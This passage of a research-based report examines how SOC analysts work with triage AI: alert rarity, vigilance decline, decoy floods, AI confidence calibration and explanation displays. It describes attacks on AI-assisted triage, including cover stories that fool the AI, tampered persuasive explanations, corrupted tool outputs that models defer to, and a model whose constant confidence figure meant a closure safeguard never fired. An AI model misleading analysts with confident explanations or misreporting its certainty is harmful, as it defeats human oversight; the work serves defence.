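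Sawyer and Hancock regard the effect as a loss of people's ability to detect and respond. Some of it could instead be reasonable caution about raising false alarms. Let *p* be the share of emails that are attacks and *r* the number of times worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. For someone with skill *d′*, the cutoff that minimises losses is:

best cutoff = ln((1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* × *r*)) ÷ *d′*

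Suppose *d′* is 2 and a missed attack is four times as bad as a false alarm. A person using the best cutoff would catch 84% of attacks at a 20% attack rate, 59% at 5% and only 27% at 1%, with no change in skill. If a missed attack were 100 times as bad, the best cutoff at 1% would again catch 84%. A SOC may therefore recover some of the loss by telling analysts how much worse a missed attack is than a wasted investigation.

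Sawyer and Hancock also consider attackers using rarity as a weapon against the human operator instead of the software. The simplest way is to attack less often. This suits an intruder who needs to get in only once, but it has little effect for most attackers, who control only their own share of the attacks an organisation receives. Any attacker who can set off a detector can also make real attacks rarer among the alerts by adding harmless ones.

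### Detection falls during a watch

Detection can also decline because people have been watching for too long, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) trace this research to British radar operators in the Second World War, who began to miss signals from submarines after about half an hour. According to the review, the decline typically begins within 15 minutes, or in as little as 8 when the task is very demanding.

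Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, looked for the same decline in a simulated cyber watch at a US Air Force laboratory. Twenty-four volunteers watched a scrolling list of network addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes and had to press a key within three seconds when a new entry exactly matched one already in its column. The display updated either 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of updates contained a match, with six volunteers in each combination. Nobody received feedback during the watch.

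Participants detected 80%, 81% and 80% of matches in the first three ten-minute periods, then 69% in the last.

| Updates per minute | Updates with a match | Matches detected, whole watch | Matches detected, last ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 89% | 75% |
| 8 | 20% | 89% | 80% |
| 16 | 5% | 56% | 44% |
| 16 | 20% | 77% | 78% |

Over the whole watch, the rarity of matches made a large difference on the fast display but none on the slow one. If that holds generally, rarity does most harm to people who are already short of time, and an attacker who floods a SOC both makes real attacks rarer among the alerts and leaves analysts less time for each alert. The evidence for this combined effect falls just short of statistical significance. The figures for the last ten minutes are less certain still, because each person in the group with the slow display and rare matches saw only four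 matches in that period.

False alarms were under 1%, which is too few to show whether people had lost skill or become more cautious.

This work differs from SOC work because a program could have found the matches, as Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge, and participants could not set their own pace. Guidetti and colleagues call the Air Force's simulations outdated, and in 2023 they knew of no other published tests of vigilance in cyber defence. Vigilance declines little or not at all in some complex tasks, especially those that combine different kinds of work. An analyst who spends 12 minutes moving between logs, user records and the IT schedule is doing varied work. Approving a long run of "harmless" verdicts is much more like watching the scrolling list, so any decline is more likely to appear there.

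### When a better filter leaves a harder queue

Sawyer and Hancock call one consequence of their result the "prevalence paradox". As automation stops more attacks, the ones that remain become rarer, and people become more likely to miss them. Whether a triage AI has this effect depends on what it removes from the queue:

odds of an attack after filtering = odds before × (share of attacks passed on ÷ share of harmless alerts passed on)

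The odds of an attack are the number of attacks divided by the number of harmless alerts. If the AI passes on a larger share of attacks than of harmless alerts, these odds are higher in the analysts' queue than among incoming alerts. For example, two AIs might each receive 1,010 alerts in a day, 10 of them from real attacks. One sorts the alerts and closes those it judges harmless. The other blocks the obvious attacks by itself and leaves the doubtful cases to analysts.

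| What analysts review | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert, without AI | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Alerts the sorting AI passes on | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| Alerts the sorting AI has closed | 1 | 900 | 0.1% |
| Alerts the blocking AI leaves | 2 | 500 | 0.4% |

The paradox therefore doesn't apply to the cases that a sorting AI passes on. Analysts who review these cases encounter attacks eight times as often as before, and they should detect a larger share of them. In his doctoral research, Sawyer (2015) found that more frequent targets raised accuracy in driving, cyberattack and battlefield tasks, but also made the work feel more demanding. A shorter queue with a higher proportion of real attacks may therefore be as tiring as a longer one.

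The same AI makes the closed cases much harder to review. Only about one in 900 is an attack, and attacks become rarer each time the AI improves. An analyst who reviews these cases for hours may stop checking them properly just when the AI has become good enough that everyone trusts it. Planting test cases among the closed ones is one way to make attacks less rare, although Sawyer and colleagues warn that artificial signals also lead people to raise more false alarms.

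Analysts can catch a smaller share of the attacks in their queue without more attacks getting through overall. If unaided analysts catch 80% of 10 attacks, they miss two. If an AI blocks eight of the 10 first, only two reach the analysts, so the total missed can't rise even if they catch neither. If the AI blocks only five, the total rises when analysts catch less than 60% of the remaining five. The paradox usually means that a SOC gains less from its AI than the AI's own accuracy suggests. The gain becomes a loss only if the AI is weak or the analysts' detection rate falls steeply.

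### Flooding the operator

Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, formally describe the opposite tactic. An ordinary denial-of-service attack sends a computer so many requests that it can't serve its real users. In an informational one, the attacker uses decoy attacks, which Huang and Zhu call feints, to set off so many alerts that people can't find the real attacks among them. In one of their examples, an attacker repeatedly fails to log in to a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The failed logins produce so many alerts that operators neglect the temperature sensors.

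Their model has six steps:

1. Attacks arrive at random intervals. Each has a fixed chance of being a decoy and is otherwise real.
2. Every attack raises one alert. The alert shows a category, such as the part of the system under attack, but not whether the attack is real.
3. An operator inspects one alert at a time and drops it when the next noticeable alert arrives.
4. An inspection that lasts long enough usually gives the right answer. A shorter one leaves the operator unsure.
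5. Software highlights one alert in every *m* and makes the others easy to ignore, which gives the operator longer for each inspection.
6. The operator gains from right decisions and loses from wrong ones. Every unresolved alert also has a cost, including those the software kept in the background.

In the version that Huang and Zhu simulate, a single formula gives the chance that the operator has enough time. Let *x* be the time an inspection needs divided by the average gap between alerts:

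chance of enough time = e^(−*x*) × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2! + … + *x*^(*m*−1)/(*m*−1)!)

If alerts arrive twice as fast as the operator can inspect them, *x* is 2 and the formula gives these results:

| Software highlights | Highlighted alerts the operator finishes | Finished inspections per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 14% | 135 |
| Every 2nd alert | 41% | 203 |
| Every 3rd alert | 68% | 226 |
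| Every 4th alert | 86% | 214 |
| Every 5th alert | 95% | 189 |

An operator who tries to inspect every alert abandons most of them. Hiding two out of three alerts lets the operator finish more inspections. Hiding more than that wastes time by lengthening inspections that were already long enough. In this model, highlighting helps only if alerts arrive faster than the operator can inspect them.

Huang and Zhu's measure of risk followed the same pattern in their simulation, falling as the software hid more alerts, up to about three in four, and then rising. They call this the law of rational risk-reduction inattention. It held when the penalty for an unresolved alert was about as large as the reward for a right decision. When the penalty was much larger, risk rose as soon as the software began hiding alerts, and they advise inspecting as many as possible, however briefly.

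That exception seems to come largely from the way the model totals costs per inspection. When a strategy highlights every fourth alert, each inspection's total includes the cost of three hidden alerts. If the strategies are instead compared on the same 1,000 alerts, every finished inspection avoids the same cost. Highlighting every third alert is then the best strategy in the table, however high the cost of an unresolved alert, provided that hurried operators remain unsure rather than give wrong answers.

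The benefit also depends heavily on assuming that operators drop their work whenever a new alert catches their attention. With *x* at 2, an operator who finished each inspection before taking the next new alert would complete 333 per 1,000, or 500 if alerts could wait in a queue. Both figures are well above the 226 from the best highlighting rule. For a SOC with an ordinary queue, the practical lesson is to stop interrupting analysts, which doesn't require hiding any particular alert.

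### A more realistic simulation

A follow-up, *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021), simulates a more realistic human operator, who becomes less efficient when too many alerts arrive during an inspection and may or may not switch to a new alert. Software learns from the results how many alerts to make less prominent after the operator opens a case of each category. This reduced simulated risk by as much as 20%.

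The software's advantage depends on how much decoys cost the attacker relative to real attacks. When a decoy cost a tenth as much as a real attack, risk rose steadily as the attacker sent a larger share of decoys, and above 80% decoys the software no longer helped. When a decoy cost half as much, the attacker did best by mixing the two about equally. Low-cost decoys are a realistic worry, since Huang and Zhu cite researchers who built tools that set off false alarms in Snort, an intrusion detector.

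No analyst took part in either study. Huang and Zhu assumed how long inspections take, how stress affects people and how bad each outcome is. Most inspections in the follow-up last between 8 and 20 seconds, which might be realistic for someone watching a control panel but not for someone investigating a laptop. The simulations give good reason to think that leaving some alerts unopened can be sensible, but a SOC can't use them to decide how many to leave.

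An attacker who knew that the software plays down alerts after a case is opened could also exploit this by sending a conspicuous decoy and starting the real attack just after it. The simulated attackers chose how often to strike and how many decoys to send, but they did not time their attacks around the software.

### What 400 decoys do to a queue

Suppose a SOC has four analysts who each spend eight hours a day reviewing alerts, at 12 minutes per alert. Together they can review 160 alerts a day, or 40% of the 400 that arrive on a normal day. If an attacker adds 400 decoys that look like the rest, the analysts can either keep to 12 minutes and review only 20% of the alerts, or review all 800 at 2.4 minutes each.

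| Decoys added | Total alerts | Share seen at 12 minutes each | Minutes each if analysts open all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 40% | 4.8 |
| 400 | 800 | 20% | 2.4 |
| 1,200 | 1,600 | 10% | 1.2 |
| 3,600 | 4,000 | 4% | 0.5 |

Each time the attacker halves the share of alerts that analysts see, the next halving takes twice as many decoys. But the defenders' staffing costs grow faster than the attacker's effort might suggest. The SOC would need four more analysts for the day to get back to 40% after the first 400 decoys.

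Analysts may find more attacks on the day of the flood by skimming every alert than by giving a fifth of them a full 12-minute review. If a full review catches 80% of attacks and analysts choose alerts at random, they find 16% of all attacks. Skimming is better if a 2.4-minute look catches more than 16%. It might well do so for a crude phishing email, but probably not for a cover story that takes ten minutes to check against another team's records. Skimming can also produce many false escalations, which take up Tier 2 analysts' time.

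A compromise is to spend one minute on each of the 800 alerts, which leaves time for 93 full reviews. This works only if reviewers can tell in that minute which 93 most need a full review. An attacker will try to make the decoys look alarming and the real attack look routine.

Decoys can do damage even when analysts dismiss them in seconds. Sawyer and colleagues describe a "prevalence denial attack", in which an attacker triggers alerts that people easily recognise as harmless, so that real attacks make up a smaller share of what analysts see. If four of the original 400 alerts were real, adding 400 decoys would cut that share from 1% to 0.5%. Analysts who reviewed 160 alerts a day would then see an average of 0.8 real attacks instead of 1.6, and might be less likely to recognise those they saw.

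Floods can also occur without an attacker. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) describes 16.9 million SOC alerts, apparently from a security vendor's customers. About 73,000 came from employees' use of AI tools, and these alerts increased nearly eightfold between February and June 2026. Coding agents routinely open command shells, read stored credentials and download packages, and a detector can't distinguish this activity from the early stages of an intrusion. Of the 73,000 alerts, 94.1% were noise and 0.02%, or about 15, were real attacks.

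AI tools account for 0.43% of all alerts, which is not yet enough to flood anyone. But growth in these alerts makes a deliberate flood harder to notice and gives intruders plenty of similar-looking activity to hide in.

### Comparing the remedies

The SOC in the example can respond to the flood in several ways. The table is based on three assumptions: 40 of the original 400 alerts come from high-value systems, all the decoys hit other systems, and analysts otherwise choose alerts at random.

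| Measure | Original alerts reviewed during the flood | How an attacker could respond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – |
| Group the 400 decoys into 20 cases | 38% | Vary the decoys, or make the real attack resemble them |
| Cap each analyst at 40 reviews | 20%, with 12 minutes for each | Hope that the real alert is among those left over |
| Reserve 40 reviews for high-value systems | All 40 alerts there, 16% of the rest | Start on an ordinary system |
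| Rest for ten minutes in every 40 | 15% | Keep the flood going |
| Bring in four more analysts | 40% | Send more decoys |

Grouping is the most efficient measure against flooding because an analyst can judge repetitive alerts together, such as 400 failed logins from one source. But the real attack may end up in the same group, and the analyst may close it with the others. Grouping software should therefore separate any alert that differs in an important way, such as the one login that succeeded. An attacker who varies the decoys enough to avoid grouping has to do more work for each one, which made flooding less effective in Huang and Zhu's simulation.

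A cap on reviews per analyst protects the quality of each review but does not improve coverage. Its value depends on what happens to the alerts above the cap, which are easy to mistake for harmless ones once they are off the screen. The simulated SOC in Huang and Zhu's follow-up handles this well by labeling uninspected alerts separately from dismissed ones and ranking the uninspected ones for later inspection. Canale's simulated company also used a fixed alert budget.

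Reserved capacity is the best protection for the systems that matter most, such as the servers that control everyone's passwords. In the example, it guarantees that someone reviews every alert from those systems, and it reduces coverage of the other systems by only four percentage points during the flood. To defeat it, an attacker has to flood the protected systems, which is difficult if only insiders can reach them but easy if they accept login attempts from the internet. Reserved capacity also gives less protection against intruders who start on an ordinary laptop, like the one in accounts.

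Rotation addresses tiredness but does not add capacity. Sawyer and colleagues recommend 30-minute shifts because detection dropped in the last ten minutes of their experiment. Detection averaged about 80% over the first 30 minutes and 78% over all 40, so resting for ten minutes in every 40 would raise average detection by only about two percentage points while cutting the number of reviews by a quarter. The decline may be greater over an eight-hour day, which the experiment could not show. It makes more sense to alternate reviews with other necessary work, such as correcting the detection rules that cause false alarms.

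Analysts should switch tasks but work on only one at a time. The University at Albany reports a study in which multitasking made people more likely to miss signs of phishing. A short warning that some messages might be phishing attempts offset part of the effect. Such a reminder is easy to add to an alert screen, but analysts may stop noticing it after seeing it a few hundred times.

### A rule for floods

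During a flood, managers will be tempted to let the triage AI close more cases until the queue returns to normal. An attacker may be counting on this. An analyst who reads a case may still catch an attacker whose cover story fooled the AI. In Microsoft's trial, analysts caught about half of the attacks that the AI had labelled harmless. If a flood of decoys causes the SOC to switch to automatic closure, no analyst will read the case, and the attacker will only have to fool the AI.

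A safer rule is never to expand the AI's authority to close alerts in response to higher volume. The AI can still group and rank alerts during a flood, since a person can correct both later. Cases that nobody has time to review stay open, labeled "not reviewed". Analysts choose some of the cases they review at random, because an attacker who can predict the ranking can stay at the bottom of it.

The SOC should also treat the flood as an incident. One of the four analysts could find out what is causing the alerts and look for other activity on the same network during the same hours. That would cut reviews from 160 to 120 and coverage from 20% to 15%, which is reasonable if the decoys are there to hide something.

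The rule needs a trigger, such as twice the usual number of alerts in a day. Attackers could stay just below it or increase the number of decoys gradually, so the SOC should also compare each week's alert count with that of a week some months earlier. Legitimate growth, such as a sudden increase in coding agents, will sometimes set off the rule. A false trigger takes some of an analyst's time but doesn't close any cases.

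The rule can't clear the backlog. With all four analysts on reviews, 640 of the 800 alerts go unread on the day of the flood. Reading them at 12 minutes each would take the whole team four more days while new alerts kept arriving, so most will never get a full review. If they stay labelled "not reviewed", an analyst who later finds an intruder can at least search that day's unread alerts, which they might not think to do if the AI had marked them harmless.

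## Confidence figures, explanations and raw evidence on the analyst's screen

When an analyst has time to open an alert, most of what they learn about it comes from one screen. It usually shows the AI's verdict, a confidence figure and a short explanation, with the original logs a click or two away. Any of these can help the analyst catch a wrong verdict, but can also lead them to stop looking.

### What a calibrated figure means

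A triage AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that verdicts given at 90% are right 90% of the time. To check this, a SOC takes cases with known answers, groups the verdicts by confidence and works out how often each group was right. Here is an invented example with 1,000 verdicts:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 | 95% | 0 points |
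| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 points |
| 60% | 100 | 45 | 45% | 15 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which weights each gap by the group's share of all verdicts:

calibration error = 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 3 percentage points

A low calibration error doesn't make a confidence figure useful. About 99% of alerts in the first worked example are harmless, so a program that labelled every alert "harmless, 99%" would have a calibration error of about zero but miss every attack. To help an analyst, the figure also has to be lower on wrong verdicts than on correct ones.

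### Why calibration fails on an attacker's cases

Calibration is an average over whatever cases were in the test. Suppose the 600 verdicts at 95% were all "harmless". The 30 wrong ones were then attacks that got through. If one attacker sent all 30, the 95% figure was accurate for the SOC as a whole, but the AI was wrong on every case from that attacker.

Let *a* be the attacker's share of the verdicts at a given confidence, *s* the AI's accuracy on those cases and *o* its accuracy on all the others:

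overall accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *o* + *a* × *s*

With *a* at 5%, *o* at 100% and *s* at zero, overall accuracy is 95%. The rarer the attacker's cases, the less they affect it. If they make up one verdict in 1,000, an AI that catches them all is only a tenth of a percentage point more accurate overall than one that misses them all.

Attackers can select such cases by testing variations against a similar AI and sending only those it clears with high confidence. Canale's borrowed cover stories suggest some of these will also fool the SOC's own AI.

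Recalibrating on recent cases doesn't solve the problem. At the sensitive setting in the earlier example, the AI wrongly labelled 5 of 50 attacks harmless, and 99.3% of its "harmless" verdicts were right. If attackers learn to get half of their attacks cleared, 25 of 785 "harmless" verdicts are wrong and only 96.8% are right. A "harmless" verdict is then about five times as likely to be wrong, but the screen still shows 99%. To correct the figure, the SOC would first have to find the 20 extra missed attacks, but the AI has labelled them harmless, which steers analysts away from them.

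Confidence figures can drift even when nobody is selecting cases. Canale trained a malware detector on three months of files and tested it on files from the following eleven. The detector still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly, but a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another.

### Confidence from inside and outside the model's text

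*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes several ways to get a confidence figure from a language model. The simplest is to ask the model for a percentage. Software can also read the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, or ask the same question several times and measure how closely the answers agree.

A confidence figure in a model's answer may contain no information. Canale trained several versions of a small open model for triage, and all of them output a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because every training example had that value. The surrounding software let a model close an alert only if its confidence was 0.9 or above, so this safeguard never blocked a closure.

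The constant confidence figure hid large differences in accuracy. In one test, 25 detected attacks depended on the model's verdict. One version of the model dismissed 15 of them, another dismissed 4 and a third dismissed none, all with a reported confidence of 0.9. Another version, trained without ten of the simulation's attack types, wrongly closed 11% of alerts on the types it had trained on and 36% on the ten it had not. An analyst would have seen nothing on the screen to show that alerts on those ten types needed more attention.

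Canale recommends leaving stated confidence out of the training examples and instead calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, calibrated on alerts kept out of training. Canale did not test this method. It should at least produce figures that vary, but they would not necessarily be low for attacks, because a cover story that leads the model to the wrong verdict presumably also raises the probability it assigns to "harmless".

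Agreement between repeated answers has a similar weakness, because a model can be consistently wrong. Canale ran one triage stage twice with the model's randomness set to zero and got the same verdict on all 169 alerts. Yet without safeguards, both Gemini models closed more than a third of the 59 alerts in that set that showed an attack.

A confidence figure computed from several tools helps only if the attacker hasn't corrupted them. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tested language models that investigate network traffic with tools, some of which returned corrupted results. Software combined the tools' outputs into a single probability. The models deferred to this probability even when it came from corrupted outputs, because it looked like one confident summary.

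The same paper also tested a trust score based on separate checks of the evidence. In 307 cases, a model given this score still adopted the corrupted label, even though the score pointed to the correct one. In 88% of those cases, the model's explanation cited one of the checks as support for the wrong label. A fixed rule that used the same score never adopted the corrupted label. A SOC that computes such a score should therefore show it directly on the analyst's screen instead of having the triage AI interpret it in prose.

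### Do confidence figures improve decisions?

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) is the most relevant test so far, but it is small, with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts with an AI's recommendation, four alerts with each of four displays. The first display had only a confidence bar, and the second had a rationale of two or three sentences. The third had a "what if" panel, which showed how the recommendation would change if a fact were different, and the fourth combined a confidence bar with a rationale that participants could open.

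| | Confidence only | Rationale only | "What if" panel | Confidence and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |

People were least accurate with the confidence bar alone, and 42% said they glanced at it but rarely looked into the details. They did significantly better with either the combined display or the "what if" panel than with the bar or the rationale alone.

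The experiment can't show whether a confidence figure is better than nothing, because every participant had some kind of explanation. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, also doesn't report how often the AI was right. If it was usually right, people may have scored higher with the combined display because they agreed with the AI more often. The same tendency could lead them astray when the AI is wrong, which is the case that matters here.

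Villavicencio and colleagues compared confidence displays with no display in a study of 192 people who were not medical professionals. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on four of them. One group saw no confidence information, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw individual words shaded by uncertainty, and a fourth saw a diagram of reasons for and against the answer, each with its own score. Everyone could open links or search the web.

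None of the three displays improved accuracy, which was 66% with no confidence information and between 62% and 65% with the displays. These differences were not statistically significant. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, on 73% of questions instead of 67%. The confidence figures came from a small OpenAI model, and the researchers deliberately left its overconfidence uncorrected because current models have the same fault. More accurate confidence figures might have helped.

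The confidence an AI displays can change how closely people check its answers, even if it doesn't make them more accurate. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, found that users agreed with the AI less often and took longer over a diagnosis when it displayed low confidence. When it displayed high confidence, they trusted it slightly more and performed slightly worse.

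If analysts respond in the same way, a low confidence figure is useful because it leads them to spend more time on a case. But this helps only when the AI reports low confidence, and an attacker who finds a message that the AI clears with 95% confidence can also shorten the analyst's review.

The AI's confidence can also affect the analyst's. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured people's confidence in their own decisions on a scale from 1 to 7. Their confidence averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low, and the type of explanation made no difference. The effect is small, but it means that the confidence an analyst records in a case file is not entirely independent evidence from the AI's verdict.

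That file may not record the AI's doubt at all. In the university SOC that built its own assistant, Banstola and colleagues found that analysts deleted the AI's stated uncertainty from 26 of 108 reports before filing them. They often had good reason. Of the 40 alerts that the AI called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless, and 15 of those came from a single detection rule about a tunnelling service that students commonly use, which is context a university analyst has and the AI lacked. But anyone who rereads such a report after a breach will not see that the AI was uncertain.

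Some designs add a recommended action to the confidence figure. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose a screen with a calibrated probability of attack, a label for uncertain cases and a recommendation based on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the recommendation is to escalate any alert with at least a 9% chance of being an attack.

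Chowdhury and Tanvir tested this on public intrusion data, with fixed rules standing in for analysts. With one of two detectors, missed attacks fell from 23,693 to 2,286, while false alarms rose from 12,959 to 20,396. But the comparison rule escalated only at 50% or above, so much of the improvement could have come from lowering the cutoff, which a SOC can do without showing anyone a percentage. A study with 40 people is planned but has not yet been run.

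These experiments give a SOC little reason to expect that a confidence percentage will help analysts catch an attacker's cases. The Microsoft trial gives a reason to doubt it, because its analysts had an accurate notice of the AI's error rates and still accepted 46% of its false "harmless" verdicts.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

A SOC can also hide the AI's verdict until the analyst has recorded their own. Psychologists call this a form of "cognitive forcing", and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which it reduced over-reliance on AI.

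The Microsoft trial suggests that, in the earlier example of 1,000 reported emails, analysts who judged first would catch about 20 of the 24 attacks that the AI had labelled harmless, instead of 13. They would also raise roughly 26 more false alarms for each extra attack they caught.

Those figures describe the analysts' first answers, so the final gain also depends on how they respond to the verdict. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) had people answer questions, read an AI's analysis and answer again. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, so changing their minds helped on average. In the written reasons the researchers coded, the most common pattern was deference to authority, appearing in 58.9% of cases. In Rajhans's experiment, people changed between 12% and 23% of their first judgments after reading the explanation.

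An analyst who judges an alert first and then defers to the AI's verdict will usually be right, because the AI usually is. But when the AI has wrongly cleared an attack, deferring discards the independent answer that judging first was meant to obtain. A SOC could prevent this by recording the analyst's first answer and sending any disagreement to a second person, who would also judge before seeing the AI's verdict.

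The main drawback of having analysts judge cases before seeing the AI's answer is the extra time, because much of the benefit of a triage AI comes from reading its work instead of doing the work again. Suppose a 12-minute review takes 45% less time with AI, in line with the smaller saving in the Cloud Security Alliance's trial. Four analysts working eight hours each could then review about 290 alerts a day. If they judged every case first and spent one more minute comparing answers, they could review only about 148. If they judged first on a random tenth of cases, they could review about 265, which is 9% fewer than 290.

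The method is practical at that scale, but it will directly protect only a tenth of cases. It also lets the SOC regularly measure how well its analysts judge cases without the AI.

### Explanations that keep trust in wrong answers

An explanation is supposed to help a person notice when the verdict is wrong. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested explanations written to prevent this. Its hypothetical attacker can't change the AI's answer but can change how the AI explains it, for example by tampering with the AI's instructions or with the software that displays its text.

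Their 205 participants came from a US university and an online marketplace for paid tasks. Each saw 40 test questions on subjects from medicine to law, with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. The researchers had a language model write the explanations in different combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, and filtered out the least convincing ones. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and reported what they had based the rating on. Fan and colleagues then calculated a trust gap:

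trust gap = average trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations − average trust in right answers with ordinary explanations

A gap of zero means that people trust wrong answers as much as right ones.

| Ratings | Average trust, wrong answers | Average trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Based on the participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
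| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |

When people relied on the explanation, as they did for about 65% of ratings, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. This may be partly because people who spotted a mistake could report that they had used their own knowledge, leaving mainly those who hadn't spotted it in the "explanation" group. Across all ratings, people trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones. But on hard questions, where they most needed help, they trusted wrong answers slightly more.

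The riskiest explanations resembled an expert's report. The two combinations with the largest gaps, 0.91 and 0.86, used citations and statistics in a neutral tone. One added step-by-step reasoning, and the other reframed the question. Flattery and sympathy generally worked less well. The exact ranking is uncertain because the study had 126 combinations, so each would have received only about 49 ratings of wrong answers if the ratings were spread evenly.

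A neutral, step-by-step account with figures and references is also how a good triage AI normally writes. An attacker who fools the AI with a cover story doesn't need to tamper with its prose, because the AI will explain the wrong verdict in the same style.

The participants were not SOC analysts. They rated their trust instead of making decisions, had no logs to check and saw wrong answers three quarters of the time. Fan and colleagues accept that trained professionals may respond differently. The results on prior knowledge suggest that experienced analysts would resist better on familiar kinds of alert but would depend more on the explanation when an attack is unlike any they have seen.

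In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) recorded how people responded to an AI's predictions and explanations in tasks such as guessing someone's income, and trained a simple model to predict those responses. They then used the model to alter the explanations, which showed how much each fact had counted towards the prediction, while leaving the predictions unchanged. The altered explanations pushed people towards biased decisions, and people generally noticed nothing odd about them. The same method could also improve decisions in most of the tasks, so the danger depends on who controls the explanations.

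A smaller study, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to security work. Its 15 participants were given security tasks and a chatbot that the researchers had secretly manipulated to give some wrong advice. Their trust in the chatbot depended on how familiar the task was and how confident they were in their own judgment.

### Attacks timed to follow correct verdicts

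An attacker might also wait for a good moment to mislead the AI. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, simulated a person doing ten tasks with an AI. After each task, the person's reliance on the AI moves a little:

new reliance = 0.8 × old reliance + 0.2 × score for the latest task

The simulated person follows the AI when reliance is at least 0.7 and otherwise decides alone. Without an attack, the AI is right 80% of the time and the person is right 90% of the time.

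An attacker with two attempts did best by making one at the beginning and one at the end. Two attacks in a row made the person stop following the AI, but if the AI gave correct verdicts in between, the person was relying on it again by the second attack. More than two attacks in ten tasks brought no extra gain.

In this calculation, an attacker with only one attempt causes the most errors by waiting until the last task. The simulated person trusts the AI from the start, so the attack works whenever it comes. After an early attack, the person does the other nine tasks alone, with a 10% error rate, whereas before a late attack they follow an AI with a 20% error rate. The error rate across all ten tasks is therefore 19% for the early attack and 28% for the late one. This difference would not matter to most intruders, because someone who needs one alert closed gains nothing from mistakes on the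 others.

The simulation's results are only as reliable as its assumptions about people. In one version, a person who has stopped following the AI always gives it a low score, even when it is right, so distrust keeps itself going.

The later explanation study allows a partial check on real people. Trust in an answer differed by only 0.01 points depending on whether the previous answer was right or wrong. Average trust fell slightly over the 40 questions, from about 4.9 to 4.5. After ten low trust ratings in a row, the next rating averaged about 2, and after ten high ratings it averaged more than 5.8. But Fan and colleagues defined these runs by the participants' own ratings, so a person suspicious of everything would produce the same pattern without having learned anything.

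These data are a weak test of the timing theory, because the study's procedure includes no mention of telling participants which answers were right. People can't learn from a run of correct answers if they don't know the answers are correct. Malamas and Koutras's simulated SOC, where some participants checked less and less as they went on, is closer to the situation an attacker would exploit.

In a real SOC, attackers hardly need to time an attack to follow a long run of correct "harmless" verdicts. With the error rates in the first worked example, the AI wrongly clears one attack in about every 2,000 alerts, so nearly every such attack will follow a long run anyway.

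### What to put on the screen

Some ideas for better displays have evidence from users behind them, but most do not.

| Display | Status | Finding or source |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure alone | Tested with security analysts and students, and with lay people | Lowest accuracy of four displays in the first test, no gain in the second |
| Confidence with a rationale | Tested with the same analysts and students | Highest accuracy of the four |
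| "What if" panel | Tested with the same analysts and students | Second-highest accuracy, most work |
| Original records beside the summary | Used in one working SOC, with no simulated attacker | Analysts kept most of the screenshots, but the effect on errors is unknown |
| Reasons for and against the verdict | Tested with lay people | No gain in accuracy, less outside checking |
| Who wrote each piece of evidence | Proposed | Fan and colleagues call for checks on where evidence comes from |
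| Marks for verified and unverified claims | Proposed | Fan and colleagues |
| Missing data | Proposed | Rajhans |
| Warning of possible manipulation | Proposed | Fan and colleagues suggest warnings for high-risk tasks |

**Authorship.** The laptop in the accounts department shows what an authorship label could add. Suppose the AI calls the 02:40 download routine maintenance. A screen that listed the source of each fact might look like this:

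| Evidence | Who could have written it | Independent record |
|---|---|---|
| The command that started the download mentions "overnight maintenance" | Whoever ran the command, possibly an attacker | The IT schedule has no update for that night |
| The laptop contacted a new address | The company's network monitor | No other machine has contacted the address |
| The user's logins that evening | The company's login system | The search failed, so nobody knows |

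The first row is the only evidence for "harmless", and an attacker could have written it. The labels have to apply to each field, not just each log, because the company's own software writes the log entry but copies in text that a visitor typed.

Pandey and Bhujang tested labels of this kind on a language model, with mixed results. Unlike their model, however, an analyst can look for a second source.

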